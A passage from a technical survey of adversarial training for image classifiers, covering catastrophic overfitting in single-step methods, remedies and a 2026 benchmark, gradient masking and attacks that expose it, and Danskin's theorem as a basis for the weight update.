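A third account goes back to label leaking. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a network by putting a fixed pattern, called a trigger, into training images, so that the network later responds to the trigger instead of the picture. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, argue that FGSM perturbations contain a weak trigger for each class and that a collapsed network reads it through a separate set of weights. Three experiments on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255 support them:

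- A penalty that pushed each perturbation away from the average for its class kept random-start training stable. It ended with 33.99% accuracy under ten PGD steps instead of 0%.
- One epoch of ordinary training on clean images brought collapsed networks out of the collapsed state, although Zhao and colleagues warn that the collapse tends to come back.
- Collapsed networks had some weights far from their layer's average. A penalty on these outliers kept all three runs stable, with 36.21% accuracy under ten PGD steps at the end. An ordinary penalty on the size of all weights did not prevent the collapse.

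Another of their findings fits the trigger explanation less well. Perturbation directions differed clearly between classes in a healthy network but overlapped completely in a collapsed one, whereas a trigger that encodes the label would have to differ between classes. Zhao and colleagues reply that the trigger is only a small part of the perturbation. That may be true, but the penalties could also have worked by smoothing the network in some other way.

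In Pan's account, the weights drift in a direction that hardly affects the training loss, so the updates do nothing to bring them back. Pan kept a running average of the weights, moving it 0.05% of the way towards the current weights after every batch. While the current weights collapsed, the averaged network kept 44% to 46% accuracy against a ten-step PGD attack. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the FGSM examples at each point. For collapsed weights, robust accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value along this line, while the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level and was no lower at the end.

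### Where the predictions differ

These accounts partly describe the same event at different levels. Weight drift can make the loss less linear, which can produce abnormal examples. But the accounts conflict on some points that experiments can test.

If collapsed networks sit at a degenerate minimum, moving there should lower the training loss. Pan's measurements suggest that it does not, at least around the time of the collapse, but there are two reasons for caution. First, Pan's training setup uses label smoothing of 0.4, which mixes the correct label with a uniform guess over the classes. With ten classes, the usual form of this smoothing keeps the loss above 1.44, while uniform guessing gives 2.30. If the measured loss includes the smoothing, 7.5% of a loss around 1.8 is about a sixth of the usable range, which is not negligible. Second, Pan concludes that the drift has a persistent bias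 under plain FGSM training, and a reward for folds like the one above would produce such a bias.

The backdoor account and the drift account also differ on where the damage is. If a small set of unusual weights carried the shortcut, repairing them should restore most of the robustness. Pan took a collapsed network and reset the layers that had changed most to their earlier values. Accuracy under PGD rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% for the healthy network. This suggests that the damage is spread across the network, but it does not directly test Zhao and colleagues' claim, because Pan restored whole layers rather than outlier weights and used an ε half as large as theirs.

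In all four accounts, the one-step direction stops matching the multi-step one. This mismatch is the best-supported immediate cause of catastrophic overfitting, but what starts it in a particular run is still unknown.

### Remedies

N-FGSM changes random-start training in two ways. As You and Lee (2025) describe it in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, it uses stronger noise and drops the clipping:

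```
noise = random values between -k*eps and k*eps     (k above 1, for example 2)
g     = gradient of cross_entropy(model(x + noise), y) with respect to noise
delta = noise + alpha * sign(g)
```

The resulting perturbations can leave the ball, which is allowed in training because only the final evaluation has to respect the limit. They are also longer than those of random-start FGSM. With k = 2 and α = ε, the mean squared change per pixel is (2ε)²/3 + ε², or 2.33ε², which is about three times as large. Short perturbations therefore cannot be the whole reason noise helps. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) offers a better explanation, which is that training on noisy inputs makes the network's gradients less sensitive to noise, so the loss is more linear. The paper tested four kinds of data augmentation (adding noise and cutting out, swapping or blending parts of images),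 and only noise had this effect.

GradAlign, the method that Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed, asks for linearity directly. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

> λ · (1 − cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η))), with η a random point of the ball

Both gradients are with respect to the input, and the penalty is zero when they point the same way. Minimising it requires differentiating a gradient, which takes a lot of computation. The penalty also needs a suitable λ and does not always prevent catastrophic overfitting. In the runs that Zhao and colleagues report at ε = 16/255, all three networks trained with GradAlign ended at 0% accuracy under ten PGD steps.

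Prior-guided starts improve the search for a perturbation rather than the network, by starting each single step from the perturbation stored for that image in the previous epoch. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* points out that two-step PGD is the same as FGSM started from an FGSM perturbation, so one step from a good stored perturbation can act like a later step in a longer search. The method also penalises the difference between the network's outputs at the start and end of the step. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) reports that starts that depend on the image prevented collapse even with large steps, while large steps from the clean image made collapse more likely.

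SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, adjusts the step size to the curvature of the loss. Let g be the gradient at the start of a step, p = sign(g) the step's direction, and g′ the gradient at its end. The slope along p is ‖g‖₁ (the sum of the absolute values of g) at the start and p·g′ at the end. The ratio of the end slope to the start slope, v, is 1 if the loss is linear and smaller if the slope falls during the step. If the slope keeps falling at the same rate, it reaches zero at a distance α/(1 − v) from the start, where α is the size of the step just taken, and a longer step would overshoot the peak. SORA replaces the numerator with a constant, caps the result at 2ε, and takes v from earlier batches to avoid extra passes. It then draws a separate step size for each pixel between zero and the result.

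This helps on PathMNIST, a set of small biomedical images on which many fast methods collapse. Accuracy there under AutoAttack was 1.90% with N-FGSM and 35.54% with SORA. Teymourian and colleagues stress the variety of step sizes, but removing the random draw lowered accuracy under ten PGD steps only from 45.56% to 45.35%. Removing the curvature rule lowered it to 17.23%, so the rule matters much more than the random draw.

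Pan's remedy leaves the attack alone and resets the weights:

```
after every batch:
    average = 0.9995 * average + 0.0005 * weights

after every epoch:
    p    = accuracy of weights on held-out images under 10 PGD steps
    best = max(best, p)
    if best - p > 8 points, the last reset was at least 3 epochs ago
       and there have been fewer than 5 resets:
        weights = average
```

The threshold of 8 points lies between the largest dip Pan saw in healthy runs (6.5 points) and the smallest first dip of a collapse (9.6). In one run, a threshold of 8 led to a final accuracy of 50.61% under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 10, the same run was reset one epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and ended at 7.94%.

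The reset fails with plain FGSM training because the average eventually drifts along with the weights. Pan therefore combined it with a one-step method that penalises differences between outputs on clean and perturbed images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs of this method collapsed without resets, but none did with them, and average accuracy under AutoAttack was then 50.45%. This evidence is limited because the rule triggered in only one of the four runs, and Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. Better evidence for the reset comes from a control in which Pan reset the same vulnerable run at a fixed epoch, without detection, and still got 49.99%.

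### The FastAT Benchmark

Papers on fast training tend to use different networks, schedules and tuning, so their results are hard to compare. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than twenty methods in one program and trained each of them three times with different random seeds. They used no extra data, a fixed ε of 8/255 and 100 epochs. The network was ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a close relative for Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. For each run they kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under ten PGD steps on held-out images. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results, with the standard deviation over the three runs in the AutoAttack column:

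| Training | Clean accuracy | Under 50 PGD steps | Under AutoAttack | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.36% | 54.17% | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 7,027 |
| PGD | 85.35% | 46.31% | 44.33% ± 0.08 | 6,954 |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 54.63% | 50.10% ± 0.18 | 2,937 |
| LIET | 80.68% | 55.97% | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 2,605 |
| Prior-guided starts | 79.72% | 55.82% | 49.89% ± 0.08 | 2,647 |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 52.87% | 47.99% ± 0.62 | 5,612 |
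| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 53.07% | 47.77% ± 0.41 | 1,941 |
| Random-start FGSM | 77.66% | 48.27% | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 1,902 |
| FGSM | 69.17% | 42.49% | 37.28% ± 0.30 | 1,996 |

NuAT penalises differences between the outputs on clean and perturbed images across a whole batch, and LIET removes the label information that causes label leaking during training. Both come within about half a point of weight-averaged PGD training and take roughly 40% as long. GradAlign takes 80% as long as PGD training and does worse than either.

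LIET beats weight-averaged PGD training by 1.8 points under a 50-step PGD attack but loses to it by 0.5 points under AutoAttack. PGD evidently misses more adversarial examples on the network trained with one step than on the one trained with PGD, so comparisons by PGD accuracy favour fast methods.

Pan and Yao write that they applied weight averaging and label smoothing to every method, but they also list "PGD-AT with weight averaging" as a separate baseline, and it is six points more robust than plain PGD training at almost the same training time. Plain PGD training used 1.30 GB of memory, while weight-averaged PGD, FGSM, random-start FGSM and N-FGSM all used 1.39 GB. The same gap of about 0.09 GB appears on the other two datasets. The plain PGD row is therefore probably the only one without an averaged copy of the weights. If so, the benchmark's claim that one-step methods can "match or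 surpass" PGD training is based on comparing averaged one-step networks with an unaveraged PGD network. The fair comparison is with weight-averaged PGD, which is still ahead on CIFAR-10.

Weight-averaged PGD training also slightly outperforms LIET on CIFAR-100 (26.90% against 26.64%). On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET roughly matches it (19.88% against 19.77%) in 40% of the time. Such results do not carry over reliably between datasets. NuAT was the best fast method on CIFAR-10, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was the lowest in the tables for both CIFAR-100 (14.41%) and Tiny-ImageNet (10.20%). All three datasets consist of small everyday photographs, and a tuned method can easily fail on other kinds of images, as the results on PathMNIST show.

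### How the best checkpoint hides a collapse

In Pan's runs under the same protocol as the table, plain FGSM collapsed around epoch 20 every time. The table's figure of 37.28% under AutoAttack very probably comes from checkpoints saved before or soon after the collapse, when the averaged weights were still robust. The low clean accuracy of 69.17% fits this, since those networks had barely finished a fifth of their training. The small standard deviation of 0.30 means only that all three runs failed at about the same time. Random-start FGSM has a much larger standard deviation, which suggests that its runs fared differently from one another.

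Zhao and colleagues print both the best and the final checkpoint, and the difference is drastic. These are their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 16/255:

| Training | Checkpoint | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under 10 PGD steps | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM | Best | 54.69% | 34.31% | 26.01% | 12.63% |
| | Final | 80.80% | 76.62% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| GradAlign | Best | 58.17% | 39.87% | 33.12% | 17.02% |
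| | Final | 70.86% | 69.51% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Outlier penalty | Best | 74.33% | 46.60% | 36.82% | 15.72% |
| | Final | 74.84% | 46.81% | 36.21% | 15.70% |

GradAlign's best checkpoint is more accurate under AutoAttack than the outlier penalty's, although only the outlier penalty completes the whole run without collapsing. Keeping the best checkpoint is sensible for anyone who just wants a usable network. But when training collapses, it has the same effect as stopping early, so the reported accuracy depends on how much the network had learned by that point.

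Checkpoint selection can also pick a network that has already collapsed. In one of Pan's runs, the chosen checkpoint had 43.2% accuracy on held-out images under ten PGD steps but only 7.5% under AutoAttack. The cosine between its one-step and multi-step attack directions was 0.055, so checking the cosine would have exposed the collapse. The same check would have missed the problem in another run, where the cosine was 0.854 and accuracy was 59.2% on held-out images under ten steps but only 25.6% on test images under 50 steps. Pan attributes this gap to memorisation of the held-out data, which would be surprising because the network never trained on those images. The longer attack may explain some of the gap. Comparisons of fast methods are much easier to judge if they report results for each run's final and best checkpoints, and the epoch of the best one.

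## Gradient masking: when the search fails and the model looks robust

A model shows gradient masking when it has adversarial examples but its gradients do not lead to them. PGD then returns harmless perturbations, and the measured robust accuracy can be far higher than the true worst-case accuracy. Masking occurs in networks that collapse during single-step training, in networks trained without any inner loop, and in defences with a component that gradients cannot pass through.

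### Why training can produce it

Write δ̂ for the perturbation that the search returns. The loss that the outer loop works with is then

> L(θ, x + δ̂, y) = highest loss in S − shortfall of the search

As with FGSM, training can reduce the loss that the search finds in two ways. It can lower the highest loss that any allowed perturbation causes, which makes the model robust, or it can widen the gap between that highest loss and the loss the search finds, which only makes the search fail.

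Adversarial training pushes the model towards masking only indirectly. The weight update treats δ̂ as a constant, so it doesn't account for how new weights would change the next search. But as long as the search finds harmful perturbations, the loss stays high and the updates keep moving the weights. Once the search fails, the loss is low and the weights change little. Masking may also be easier to reach than real robustness, because it only requires changes along the search's paths, while real robustness requires correct answers throughout the ball.

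A weak search during training makes gradient masking much easier. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* reports that a network trained on FGSM examples had 96.94% accuracy under FGSM but 0.38% under seven PGD steps.

### When cross-entropy runs out of digits

A very confident model can stop the search through rounding alone. Let z_y be the logit of the correct class and pᵢ the probability that the model gives to class i. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the input is

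> (p_y − 1) · ∇z_y + sum over rivals i of pᵢ · ∇zᵢ

The first term lowers the correct class's logit and the others raise the rivals' logits. With two classes and a logit gap of G between them, both factors have the size 1/(1 + e^G). This is never exactly zero, but a computer that stores numbers in 32 bits has to round. Just below 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so once the gap exceeds about 17, p_y rounds to 1 and p_y − 1 becomes zero. The rival's probability survives longer because the format can store very small numbers:

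| Logit gap | Exact size of both factors | Correct-class factor in 32 bits | Rival factor in 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | −0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 40 | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0 | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 110 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0 | 0 |

At a gap of 40, the search still raises the rival's logit but takes no account of the correct class's. A sign step uses only the gradient's sign, so even a factor of 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ gives a direction, unless later multiplications in the backward pass round it to zero. Above a gap of about 104, both factors are zero, because the smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. (Some hardware treats everything below about 10⁻³⁸ as zero, which lowers the limit to about 87.) PGD then stays where it is, because the sign of zero is zero.

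A logit margin avoids the problem. Its derivative is −1 for the correct class's logit and +1 for the strongest rival's, whatever the gap.

Suppose a linear two-class model classifies a CIFAR-10 image with a gap of 120, and all 3,072 pixels matter equally. Moving every pixel by ε in the harmful direction lowers the gap by 160, to −40, so an adversarial example exists. But the cross-entropy gradient at the clean image is exactly zero. Random pixel changes mostly cancel out, so a random start shifts the gap by only about 1.7 (one standard deviation). The gap would have to fall by 16, almost ten standard deviations, before any gradient appeared, so no realistic number of restarts would be enough. A single step of size ε along the sign of the margin's gradient finds the adversarial example.

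Multiplying all of a model's logits by 10 changes none of its answers, so its true robustness stays the same. But it can widen the gaps between logits so much that the gradient rounds to zero, which raises the accuracy measured under attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, rescaled the logits of a CIFAR-10 network published by Atzmon and colleagues. With the original logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD had almost no effect. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make PGD work.

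The choice of loss had a similar effect. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy left the same network at 79.67% accuracy, close to its 81.30% on clean images. When Croce and Hein instead used a logit margin divided by another difference of logits, so that the scale cancels, accuracy fell to 41.16%. The published figure was 43.17%, so the network's designers had evidently used a suitable attack. Another CIFAR-10 network, with a published accuracy of 31.4%, scored 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack and 0.00% under the scaled margin loss.

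Most networks are less extreme. Across 43 networks, average accuracy under the best fixed-step version of PGD was 54.84% with the cross-entropy loss and 50.42% with the ordinary margin loss.

### Rough surfaces and unsuitable steps

A gradient can also be correct and still useless, because it describes only the immediate neighbourhood of a point. Let δ be a single number between −1 and 1, with the loss

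> δ + 0.05 · sin(100δ)

The loss rises by about 2 across the interval, but it has about 32 ripples and slopes downwards on 44% of the interval. PGD with tiny steps climbs to the nearest crest and stops, so only about one start in 32 reaches the highest crest. About 95 starts would give a 95% chance of reaching it.

Steps of 0.063 are as long as one ripple, so they land on the same part of each ripple, where the slope always has the same sign. The search goes all the way to the top from 56% of the starts and to the bottom from the rest, so four starts give a 96% chance of reaching the top at least once. On a rough surface, the step size can therefore matter more than the number of restarts.

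A fixed step can fail on smoother surfaces too. In the earlier example, PGD ended up alternating between two points on either side of a fold. Croce and Hein ran 1,000 steps of PGD with momentum on several well-known networks, with step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. At every step size, the loss tended to level off below the value that Auto-PGD reached. With cross-entropy, Auto-PGD beat the best of six PGD variants on 32 of 43 networks. The exceptions were mainly networks on which PGD worked best with the very large step of 2ε. Croce and Hein suspect that gradients on these networks are so poor that PGD with such steps amounts to "an informed random search".

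### Components that block the gradient

Some defences mask gradients by design. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.1 before the network sees it. A tiny change in a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. But moving a pixel from 0.44 to 0.46 changes its rounded value from 0.4 to 0.5, so adversarial examples can still exist.

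Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call masking of this kind obfuscated gradients, to distinguish it from masking that a network learns in training. Their remedy for rounding and similar operations keeps the real operation in the forward pass and replaces it in the backward pass:

```
z     = g(x + delta)               (g is the defence's rounding)
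loss  = cross_entropy(f(z), y)
g_z   = gradient of loss with respect to z
delta = delta + alpha * sign(g_z)  (as if g had slope 1)
```

This works because g(x) is close to x, so its overall slope is close to 1 even though its local slope is 0. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. Using the smooth replacement in both passes was much less effective or failed completely, because the attack then searched for errors in a different model.

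A defence that transforms the image at random before classifying it causes a different problem, because the gradient from one random draw may be a poor guide to the gradient from the next. The attacker can average the gradients of several draws. Suppose the average gradient for a pixel is 1 and the random variation around it has a standard deviation of 5. One draw gives the correct sign 58% of the time, and the average of 20 draws gives it 81% of the time.

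Some defences run an optimisation loop on the image before classifying it, and gradients that pass through so many repeated operations tend to vanish or explode. Athalye and colleagues avoid differentiating through the loop by writing the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and produces only images that the loop leaves unchanged, and then searching over z.

They applied these techniques to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks reduced four of these to 0% accuracy and the others to 5%, 9% and 55%. These figures exclude the adversarial training that three of the seven papers had also proposed adding. The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, and the one by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy.

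Similar defences continued to appear. Croce and Hein tested ME-Net, which removes random pixels and reconstructs the image. The adversarially trained version had a published accuracy of 52.8%, and attacks that averaged 20 gradients per step helped reduce it to 26.3%. They also tested a network whose layers pass on only their largest values, which makes its output jump as the input changes. Auto-PGD on the scaled margin, with five restarts, reduced its accuracy from the published 52.4% to 31.27%, and a random search that used no gradients reduced it to 20.44%. With more queries and restarts, the random search reduced accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

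Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that most of the apparent robustness of defences based on injected noise often comes from obfuscated gradients, and that such a defence can still pass the usual checks for them.

### The case of adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, wanted to make adversarial training work on ImageNet, where earlier attempts had produced almost no robustness to multi-step attacks. They added a penalty to the training loss:

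> λ · average of ‖f(x) − f(x + δ̂)‖²

Here f gives the logits, so the penalty encourages the network to produce similar logits for the clean image and its perturbed version. The network can achieve this by being stable throughout the ball, but the penalty is also small whenever the search returns a perturbation that happens not to change the logits.

The reported accuracy under white-box attack at ε = 16/255 was 1.5% for the best earlier defence, 3.9% for adversarial training on a mixture of clean and perturbed images, and 27.9% for logit pairing. Each attack was meant to make the network output one particular wrong class (a targeted attack). The attacks used at most ten steps of at most 2/255, so a pixel could move by at most 20/255, or 1.25ε, which is less than the 2ε needed to cross the ball from one edge to the other.

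Four months later, *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) reported attacks on the ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Increasing the number of attack steps in the released evaluation code from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy considerably. Under the paper's own PGD attack of up to 1,000 steps, the network classified 0.6% of the images correctly and assigned 98.6% to the attacker's chosen class. An untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong class, reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

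Their plots showed that the loss close to the image was sometimes lower and bumpier than in an ordinary network. The search succeeded but needed more steps. In private correspondence, Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but said their published figures came from other models, which they had not released. The attack therefore shows that the released model is not robust, but it is only indirect evidence against the figure of 27.9%. Engstrom and colleagues also tested a model trained with pairing on clean images, whereas the original paper mainly recommended combining pairing with adversarial training.

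Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested these combinations and two cheaper methods that Kannan and colleagues had proposed. Clean logit pairing asks for similar logits on two random training images, which usually belong to different classes. Logit squeezing penalises large logits. Neither method runs an inner loop. Mosbach and colleagues first tuned the step size and number of steps, and then added restarts. These are their results for 1,000 MNIST images at ε = 0.3:

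| Training | 40 steps of 0.01, 1 start | 200 steps of 0.2, 1 start | 200 steps of 0.2, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing, clean images | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training with pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

The first column uses the standard MNIST settings, under which logit squeezing looks like a real defence. Taking more and larger steps removed nearly half of its apparent robustness, and adding restarts removed most of the rest. The strongest attack computed two million gradients per image, compared with 40 for the standard attack.

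The cause can't be the saturation described above, since logit squeezing keeps the logits small. An attack that estimates the slope from the model's outputs, without backpropagation, still left logit squeezing at 54.1% accuracy with a single start. This suggests that the loss surface is rough, so even a correct slope leads to the nearest low peak. Mosbach and colleagues recorded the final losses of 10,000 starts on individual images. On some images, only a few starts reached a loss above −log 0.1, or 2.30. Above that value, the correct class has a probability below 0.1, so with ten classes another class must be more probable.

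The results for Tiny ImageNet, at ε = 16/255 with targeted attacks, show how a weak search can reverse a ranking:

| Training | 10 steps of 2/255, 1 start | 400 steps of 4/255, 1 start | 400 steps of 4/255, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released pairing model | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Half clean, half adversarial images | 25.1% | 13.5% | 9.4% |
| The same with pairing | 26.3% | 18.7% | 13.5% |
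| Adversarial images only | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
| The same with pairing | 25.4% | 19.6% | 16.5% |

The released model is the most robust by more than five points under the ten-step attack, but the least robust by almost six under the strongest attack.

The table also shows some benefit from pairing, which added four points to training on mixed batches but almost nothing to training on adversarial images alone. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with pairing on clean images kept 10.7% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 7.3% for the best network trained adversarially without pairing. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether such gains are real or appear only because their strongest attack still could not search the loss surface properly.

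### What restarts can repair

Restarts worked against logit squeezing because some starting points led to adversarial examples. The attack still failed on 5% of images after 10,000 starts. By the 3/p rule for restarts, either these images had no adversarial example, or the share p of starting points that led to one was very probably below about 0.0003.

If p is practically zero, adding more starts doesn't help. This happens when the loss has no useful gradient at any point that a random start is likely to reach, as in the saturated model with a gap of 120 or a network that rounds its input coarsely. The attacker then has to change the loss or compute the gradient differently before restarts can help.

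The guided margin attack, or GAMA, which Sriramanan and colleagues introduced, changes the loss during the search. It maximises

> p_rival(x + δ) − p_y(x + δ) + λ · ‖p(x + δ) − p(x)‖²

where p(x) is the list of class probabilities for the image x and p_rival is the highest probability among the wrong classes. The last term rewards any change in the prediction. Its weight λ shrinks to zero during the search, so the final steps maximise the margin alone. The extra term has zero gradient at the clean image, and the search begins by moving each pixel by ε up or down at random.

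Sriramanan and colleagues illustrate the idea with the function 1 − x(x − 2)(x + 1)², which has a low peak of height 1 at x = −1 and a higher one of height 5.85 at about x = 1.37. Small uphill steps from x = −2 stop at the low peak. With (x + 2)² added, the sum keeps rising from x = −2 to about x = 1.70, so the search passes the low peak. As the extra term fades, the search settles on the high peak. In a real network, the extra term's gradient gives more weight to classes whose probabilities have already changed a lot, which keeps the search moving in a consistent direction.

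On ten CIFAR-10 defences, one 100-step run of GAMA lowered accuracy by 2 to 5.5 percentage points more than 100 steps of ordinary PGD. Part of this difference comes from using a margin loss instead of cross-entropy. Five GAMA runs instead of one lowered accuracy by only another 0.1 to 0.4 points, so on these networks the better loss mattered far more than extra restarts.

### Masking in a recent benchmark

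The FastAT Benchmark of April 2026 contains what looks like a severe case of gradient masking in ELLE, a single-step method. ELLE encourages the loss to be locally linear, which should make the search easier. Pan and Yao report that its accuracy over three CIFAR-10 runs averaged 47.2% under 50 PGD steps (standard deviation 8.8 points) and 32.5% under AutoAttack (standard deviation 25.3 points).

The table does not list the individual runs, but it is possible to infer roughly what happened. If two of three runs have the same accuracy and the third is lower, the third equals the mean minus 2/√3 (about 1.15) times the sample standard deviation. Applying this to each column gives:

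| Attack | Reported mean and deviation | Two similar runs (inferred) | Third run (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 PGD steps | 50.74% ± 3.46 | 52.7% | 46.7% |
| 20 PGD steps | 48.89% ± 5.98 | 52.3% | 42.0% |
| 50 PGD steps | 47.19% ± 8.82 | 52.3% | 37.0% |
| AutoAttack | 32.46% ± 25.27 | 47.0% | 3.3% |

The AutoAttack estimate depends little on the assumption that two runs were alike. If no run exceeded 51%, slightly above the best average in the benchmark, the lowest run must be between 3.3% and 3.7%. The PGD estimate is less certain because the benchmark lists the same deviation, 8.82, for clean accuracy and for 50 PGD steps. One of them may be a copying error, although 8.82 fits the upward trend from 10 to 50 steps.

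If the inference is right, one of the three networks had almost no robustness but still classified more than a third of the images correctly under 50 PGD steps. It was only about six points behind the others under the ten-step attack used to select checkpoints. Pan and Yao attribute ELLE's large variation to catastrophic overfitting.

Masking does not always make results vary between runs. SSAT, another single-step method in the benchmark, had 51.46% accuracy under 50 PGD steps but only 38.33% under AutoAttack. The gap was 13 points, compared with less than four for PGD training with averaged weights. SSAT's standard deviations over three runs were only 0.57 and 1.55 points, so the runs evidently had much the same weakness, and repeating the training with a new random seed would not have exposed it.

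## What an imperfect inner search does to the trained model

The inner search usually fails less badly than it does under gradient masking. It finds a harmful perturbation but not the worst one, and the outer loop updates the weights as if it were the worst. Is that update still correct, and would a stronger search during training make the network more robust?

It helps to split the quantity that matters into parts:

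> worst-case loss on new images = training loss at the perturbations found + shortfall of the search + gap between training images and new images

The weight updates lower the first part, and a better search lowers the second. The third would remain even if the search were perfect.

### Danskin's theorem

The weight update treats the perturbation as fixed, although the search would find a different one with the new weights. A theorem that John Danskin proved in the 1960s justifies this.

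Let φ(θ) be the highest loss that any allowed δ causes for one image. In the version that Mądry and colleagues use, the theorem has these conditions:

- The perturbation set S is compact, which for a ball means that it includes its boundary.
- For every δ in S, the loss is differentiable in the weights θ.
- The gradient with respect to the weights, ∇L, changes continuously with both θ and δ.

If the weights then move in a direction h, φ changes at the rate

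> φ′(θ; h) = max over δ* of h · ∇L(θ, x + δ*, y)

where δ* runs over all the perturbations that reach the maximum. If there is only one, φ has an ordinary gradient, and it equals ∇L at that δ*. The best perturbation may shift as the weights change, but the shift has no first-order effect, because no small allowed move away from a maximum raises the loss at a positive rate. Training on the worst-case image as if it were ordinary data is then exactly gradient descent on φ.

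### Where real networks break the conditions

ReLU and max-pooling units have kinks, so the loss is not differentiable everywhere. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks have measure zero and that training will never land on one. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) instead uses a more general version of Danskin's theorem, which allows kinks but still requires at least one true maximiser.

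PGD is not guaranteed to find a true maximiser. Mądry and colleagues argue that a local maximum is the global maximum of some smaller set S′ around it, so the update is right for an attacker confined to S′. This argument is correct but weak, since S′ can be a small part of the ball and can change with every search. A bad inner solution can also stop training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* gives an example in which the gradient at the wrong point is zero, so the weights don't change even though the worst-case loss could still fall. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) concedes that the theorem does not strictly apply to an approximate search, and relies instead on experience that training works well against the kind of perturbation it used.

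The last difficulty is that several perturbations can reach the same maximum, and the theorem then requires all of them. This can happen even if the network is smooth and the search is perfect.

### A step that raises the worst-case loss

*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that a corollary Mądry and colleagues derived for this case is false. The corollary was that the negative gradient at any single maximiser, if nonzero, is a direction in which φ falls.

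The original proof takes h to be the gradient at one maximiser and shows that φ rises when the weights move along h. The next step is that φ therefore falls when they move along −h. This follows if φ is differentiable, but a maximum of several functions can have a kink, where φ can rise in both directions, as |t| does at t = 0.

Cevher, one of the co-authors, illustrates this in the talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* with the loss θδ, where δ lies between −1 and 1. At θ = 0, every δ is a maximiser. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, so the update moves θ below 0 and raises the worst-case loss |θ|. This refutes the corollary, but θ = 0 already minimises the worst-case loss, so no update could have reduced it.

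With two weights, the usual update can fail even where a better one exists. Take the loss

> L = θ₁ + 2δθ₂ + δ², with δ between −1 and 1

At θ = (1, 0), it has two equal maxima, δ = 1 and δ = −1, both with loss 2. The gradient with respect to the weights is (1, 2) at the first and (1, −2) at the second. With a learning rate of 0.1, the possible updates give:

| Update uses | New weights | Loss at δ = 1 | Loss at δ = −1 | Worst-case loss |
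|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before the update) | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Gradient at δ = 1 only | (0.9, −0.2) | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Average of both gradients | (0.9, 0) | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The usual update lowers the loss at the perturbation it trained on by 0.5 but raises the worst-case loss by 0.3. A smaller learning rate does not help, because the worst-case loss after a step of size η is 2 + 3η. Danskin's formula also gives a rate of change of 3 along −(1, 2), the larger of −5 and 3.

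Exact ties are rare, but near-ties cause the same problem. At θ = (1, 0.01), δ = 1 is the only maximiser and the theorem guarantees that a small enough step lowers the worst-case loss, but the learning rate must be below about 0.013. At 0.1, the loss rises from 2.02 to 2.28. Mądry and colleagues also found near-ties when they ran PGD from many starting points, with maxima that were far apart and nearly equal in height. This finding supports using a single start in training, but it also weakens the theory behind the weight update.

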